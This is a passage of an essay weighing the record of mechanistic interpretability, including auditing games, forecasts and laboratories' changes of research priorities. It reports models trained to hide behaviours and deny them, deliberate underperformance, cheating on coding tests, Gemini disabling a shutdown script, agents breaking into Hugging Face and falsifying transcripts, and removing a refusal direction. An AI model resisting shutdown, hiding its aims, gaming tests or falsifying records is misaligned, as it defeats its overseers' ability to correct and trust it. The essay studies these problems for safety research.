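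The broadest comparison is AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents that described it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one other tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

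| Investigator's additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many opening words that the target must use in its answers | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

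The three best tools needed no access to activations. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but they did slightly worse than chat alone on the models given the stronger training against confession.

SAEs helped in one group of runs, on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents for AI governance suggested what to ask. It succeeded in 15 of 16 with text completion and a helper model. In another case, latents for the format of programming contests were a clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. That failure was partly due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one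 might get more from the same latents.

AuditBench also favours questioning in some respects. Text completion worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding more than 80 percent of the time, presumably because those models could reproduce similar documents. A model with an accidental fault may have no such text to reproduce. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Jordan Taylor and others in which questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

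Activations are more useful when auditors have a copy of the model from before the suspect training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared several methods on models with emergent misalignment. NLAs scored well above a method that used only the models' answers. But the best method on average needed no training and used the difference between the two versions' activations, so auditors could benefit from access to activations without a dictionary or a verbaliser.

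Subtracting one version of a model from another misses any fault present in both, because the fault cancels out. A complete list of features would still include it. SAEs would be more likely to prove necessary in an audit game where both versions share the fault and auditors have no training data to search.

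## Forecasts about the field, and how the laboratories changed course

Interpretability researchers and their critics have also made predictions about the field itself. The outcomes show how well the people closest to the work judged its prospects, and laboratories partly relied on those judgements when they chose what to fund. A wrong prediction of this kind doesn't refute any claim about features or circuits.

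### "Primarily an engineering problem"

In October 2023, when Anthropic published its dictionary of features for the one-layer transformer, Olah wrote on social media that a year earlier superposition had been his main reason to fear that mechanistic interpretability might be a dead end. He now thought superposition was "primarily an engineering problem", still hard but with less fundamental risk. If he was right, more compute and better training methods should have been enough to extract the features of large models, without a new theory of what a feature is.

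In one respect the engineering went as well as Olah had hoped. Less than eight months later, Templeton and colleagues had working SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. But many of the difficulties since then have not been about scale. Researchers still lack an agreed definition of a feature, the sparsity penalty encourages absorption, and dictionaries with different starting weights overlap less as they grow. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes Olah's later suggestion that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

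A sceptic in an online discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, judged the prospects better and counted the new dictionary results in the field's favour. But the sceptic noted that current methods still failed to explain much of a model's performance, and took this as a sign that ambitious success and practical use were both far off. Google DeepMind's team gave a similar reason when it changed course in late 2025.

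### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. He thought three were likely: Anthropic would interpret hand-picked latents from the inputs that activate them, make hand-picked edits to the model's behaviour, and offer a proof of concept for some useful kind of task. The seven he thought unlikely included beating fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, removing a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods can, and using an SAE to detect anomalies.

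*Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared 16 days later. Casper judged that it had done the three things he considered likely and none of the seven he considered unlikely. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it achieved, where p was the probability he had assigned, and −p points for each thing it did not. A paper that exactly met his expectations would score about zero, and this one scored −0.74. Casper concluded that it had underperformed, and he began to worry that Anthropic's interpretability work might serve the company's image more than safety.

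The total is weak evidence for that conclusion, because one more success would have added a full point and raised the score to 0.26. The pattern is more informative, because Casper correctly expected demonstrations without competitive comparisons. His list was also public, specific and early, unlike most forecasts about the field.

However, Casper was predicting what a team would publish, and the absence of a published comparison doesn't show that SAEs would have done badly in it. AxBench and the detection studies made the comparisons over the following year, and SAEs did worse than the alternatives in most of them. Those results are better evidence about SAEs than Casper's score is, but his list had included several of the right tests before anyone had the results.

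### Reliable detection by 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", able to find faults reliably even in highly advanced systems. The deadline for that bet falls between 2030 and 2035.

Amodei's goal for 2027 is close enough to assess, though "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. Because it is a goal and not a forecast, missing it would be less embarrassing. Amodei did not list the problems or say what success rate would count as reliable, so people could dispute whether the goal was met.

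The evidence from December 2026 is discouraging. In the game with the fictional Oxford study, auditors who had natural language autoencoders but not the training data usually failed to find the hidden aim. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such tools as not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic would need a large improvement within about a year to meet the goal under any ordinary reading.

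In July 2026, in the year's largest AI security incident, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR then spent six days at OpenAI investigating, mainly by reading about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never occur in METR's 91-page report.

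METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so investigators had good reason to want another source of evidence. But METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Nobody reported using interpretability, so the incident is not evidence that it would have failed. The incident also happened at a different company from the one whose goal Amodei was describing.

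### DeepMind's proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Joshua Engels and six colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. They changed course partly because ambitious work, including their own, had disappointed them, and partly because models had begun to show behaviours worth investigating, such as recognising when they were being tested and exploiting flaws in their rewards.

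In their new approach, researchers start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, which they call a North Star. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading what the model writes, and develop new ones only if those fail.

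The team thought it had spent much of 2024 measuring the wrong thing. It had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what an SAE with a given error could do. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the researchers learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation. They learned much more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent, where their prediction failed.

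They also admit that in 2024 they "would certainly have predicted" that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as being in a test. They say that when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best method was a direction computed from one pair of prompts. Predictions recalled afterwards normally deserve little credit, but this recollection is more credible because the prediction turned out wrong.

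A proxy task can still test understanding. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared models trained to reason at length with their base models, and found that they differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the model backtracks with "Wait". They suspected that the base model could already backtrack and that training had mostly taught it when to do so. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer it towards backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is a good prediction by the standards of *Zoom In*, because nobody had run such a hybrid before and it could easily have failed.

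Other work in the new style doesn't involve activations. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems, and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied. Another organisation, Palisade, later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

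The announcement drew objections from people who wanted a more ambitious field. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that scientists can rarely predict how a major breakthrough will be useful, and asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin restricted to plans that would pay off within ten years. Another replied that most progress is incremental. The DeepMind researchers conceded that the first reader might be right and that some of the field should work from curiosity, but they thought too many people already did, because researchers enjoy that work most.

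*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that if researchers score both understanding and task performance, the performance score will crowd out the other because it is easier to measure. DeepMind's team had already warned about a version of this problem. A lie detector that catches only a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep questioning whether the proxy still tracks the goal, which depends on researchers' judgement, as the old approach did.

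### Gao's defence of the ambitious aim

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after DeepMind's post. He argued that full understanding is worth pursuing because it makes problems easier to diagnose, and compared it to using a proper debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing. He also argued that methods people understand are more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before they fail.

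Gao also pointed to progress. In November 2025, he and colleagues at OpenAI had trained small transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They could then isolate small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability, but larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability.

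This approach is a hard test of the core claim because it requires circuits that people can follow from beginning to end. But researchers built the networks to be readable, and they had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Google DeepMind's researchers saw no sign that such methods would become efficient enough for the most capable models. Gao and colleagues had preliminary results on explaining ordinary networks with sparse ones. If those hold up, researchers should be able to use a circuit from the sparse network to predict the effect of an edit to the ordinary one, which would answer much of this objection.

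### Sharkey's waves and parameter decomposition

Lee Sharkey, who had helped introduce SAEs to the field, wanted to keep the ambitious aim but replace the method. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025), published in June 2025, described the field's history in Kuhn's terms. In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain interpretable structure, but polysemantic neurons led to a crisis. In the second, from 2022, they turned to superposition and sparse dictionaries. Sharkey thought this wave had also reached a crisis, and that DeepMind's negative results of March 2025 were the final trigger.

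The problems on his list include absorption, features with several dimensions and the lack of a definition of a feature. He adds that the field could have anticipated its first crisis, because neuroscientists had observed neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998 and had used sparse dictionaries since 1996. Kuhn's scheme describes how researchers lost confidence, but we can judge whether they were right to only if the proposed replacement makes predictions.

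The replacement is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts instead of its activations. Consider a layer that doubles its first input and triples its second. One component could do the doubling and another the tripling, and together they add up to the layer's weights. For the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 0), and removing the second component changes nothing. Sharkey calls such components mechanisms if they meet three conditions:

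- They add up to the network's original weights.
- As few of them as possible are needed on each input.
- Each is as simple as possible.

All three conditions matter even in this small example. If the doubling were split into two components that each pass on the first input once, the weights would still add up, but the input (1, 0) would need two components instead of one. A single component for the whole layer would satisfy the second condition, since every input would need just one, but it would fail the third because it includes the tripling even when the second input is zero.

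Sharkey expects this to prevent splitting and absorption. An SAE can have any number of latents, including a hundred for the word "the", whereas components must share a fixed set of weights. If the components add up to the whole network, no mechanism can be missing, though some components might be badly chosen. He stressed that these advantages existed only "in theory", because the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to demonstrate them.

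By the start of 2026, parameter decomposition had met only modest predictions. It recovered already known mechanisms in several toy models. Sharkey had promised a more scalable method soon, and he, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun published one later the same month. In November 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith used an extension of that method to recover the expected two-step circuit from a small induction model. They also found components in GPT-2 Small for concepts such as golf and basketball.

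These are fair tests because the mechanisms are known and the method could have returned the wrong answer. But they don't test Sharkey's main promise, that components will avoid the defects of SAE latents in a real language model. A good test would decompose one model both ways, use each decomposition to predict the effects of a set of new edits, and compare the errors.

In a comment on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai questioned whether the idea was new. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in several of Sharkey's sentences and found that they still made sense as a description of existing work. Sharkey answered that he had not called it a new paradigm, and that a method designed to fix the second wave's problems would naturally resemble the second wave. He does, however, reject the first claim of *Zoom In*, that features are the fundamental units of networks, and gives that role to mechanisms.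 In his proposal, a feature is whatever property of the input activates a mechanism.

### The case that the aim was mistaken

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had reached a much harsher conclusion in May 2025. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, which scientists don't understand by tracing every part. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow individual molecules, and people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they chose one parking space over the one beside it.

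Their best argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. If a description that short captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far simpler model.

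One reply is that nobody needs the whole explanation at once. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and software can search a list too long for anyone to read. This is enough to defend the core claim, since a network could consist of understandable parts even if nobody could take in all of them together. But the argument still counts against the plan for safety, because a statement that a model will never deceive its users has to cover the cases that a summary omits.

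Hendrycks and Hiscott also list five disappointing methods, but one of them, saliency maps, is the kind of research Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude. Another example, a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, counts against the field more directly. The researchers needed months to find components involved in a single task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. AI agents have since greatly reduced the labour, but automation alone doesn't make an explanation hold in a new format.

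They recommend replacing circuits with representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. AxBench gives this some support, since simple difference vectors steered better than SAE latents. But representation engineering usually treats a concept as a direction in the activations, which Olah called the field's core hypothesis. Its successes are therefore evidence against the need for circuits, but they don't undermine the idea that networks represent concepts in a form people can find.

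Hendrycks later called the outcome in DeepMind's announcement "entirely foreseeable", and recalled leaving interpretability out of an earlier list of research problems because of these doubts. That shows consistent scepticism, but Casper's predictions were a much better forecast, since omitting a topic from a list specifies no result or date.

Christopher Potts of Stanford University answered sceptics in *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research* (2025). He uses an example from his course on language understanding to show what he thinks is missed by testing only a program's behaviour. A program labels number words as even or odd and passes every test, but its code contains a list of the tested words and answers "odd" to everything else. More tests would expose this program, but a slightly better one could pass those too. Anyone who reads the code can see the fault immediately.

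The example explains why people want to look inside a model, but it doesn't show that they can, since a trained network has no such readable code. Potts doesn't defend every method. He co-wrote AxBench and was dismissive of Cammarata's essay, and Google DeepMind's researchers thank him as one of the people who argued for their pragmatic approach before they did. He thinks scepticism about particular tools shouldn't become scepticism about studying a model's internals.

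### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic, where Olah and Amodei had argued for full understanding, changed course a year after DeepMind. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

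A complete account had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives reasons for changing course that are unrelated to any failure. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to know why. Models were also doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

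This last reason complicates the argument for simple methods. DeepMind's researchers could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning, because the confusion appeared in the text. If later models write less of their reasoning down, that method will work less often, and access to activations will become more valuable. Circuit analysis won't necessarily become more valuable, though, because the tools that Anthropic is adopting translate activations into text without identifying the steps of a computation.

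### Degeneration, a discarded belt or a new programme

On the least charitable reading, the promise of complete understanding justified investment in the field for years, and when predictions based on it failed, researchers at the laboratories redefined success as something they could already do. Asked whether they were just giving up, Google DeepMind's researchers answered "Maybe?" and agreed that in a strictly technical sense they were.

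They also suggest an explanation that fits this reading. They think networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded on the legible structure and made little progress on the rules of thumb. This may well be true, but as it stands it fits any result, because any success can be put down to legible structure and any failure to messy rules. To make the explanation progressive, someone would have to say in advance which behaviours are legible.

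But Lakatos's complaint was about people who protect a theory from its failures. The DeepMind researchers published their failed prediction, said what they had got wrong, and mostly left the programme. They don't use the explanation about messy rules to justify reducing their investment. Their response is hard to call degeneration, whatever it implies about the work itself.

A defender of the field could say that the laboratories discarded only part of the protective belt, because SAEs and the plan to list every feature were methods. Much of the new work still depends on directions in activations and makes predictions from them. DeepMind's researchers cite as an example an earlier claim that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. The claim implied that removing the direction would make the model answer harmful questions, and removing it had that effect.

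This defence works for directions but not for circuits. The core claim was that people can understand the computations a network learns, and almost none of the new work depends on it. Steering vectors and tools that translate activations into text can work even when nobody knows how the model uses those vectors or activations, so their success doesn't support the core claim.

This may still be a new programme under an old name, and DeepMind's researchers nearly say so. They write that their approach is really something broader than mechanistic interpretability, and that the name doesn't matter to them. The team used to require that its work both use a model's internals (the "mechanistic" part) and aim at understanding (the "interpretability" part), but it now accepts work that does either.

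This is the most accurate of the three readings, with one correction. A programme in Lakatos's sense needs a hard core, and the pragmatic approach doesn't have one. It is a way of choosing problems and checking results, with no general claim about neural networks that its members would defend against an unfavourable experimental result. Laudan's standard of solved problems suits it better. Lakatos's question now applies mainly to the people who still hold the core claim. They include Gao, Sharkey and Cammarata, who disagree about whether to make networks sparse, split up their weights or read their neurons directly.

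The decisions of DeepMind and Anthropic are not additional evidence against that claim. DeepMind changed course largely because of failed predictions that its own and other teams had already published, so counting both the failures and the change of course counts the same results twice. Anthropic acted partly because of the urgency of current safety problems, which would be a reason to change priorities even if the ambitious work had been going well.
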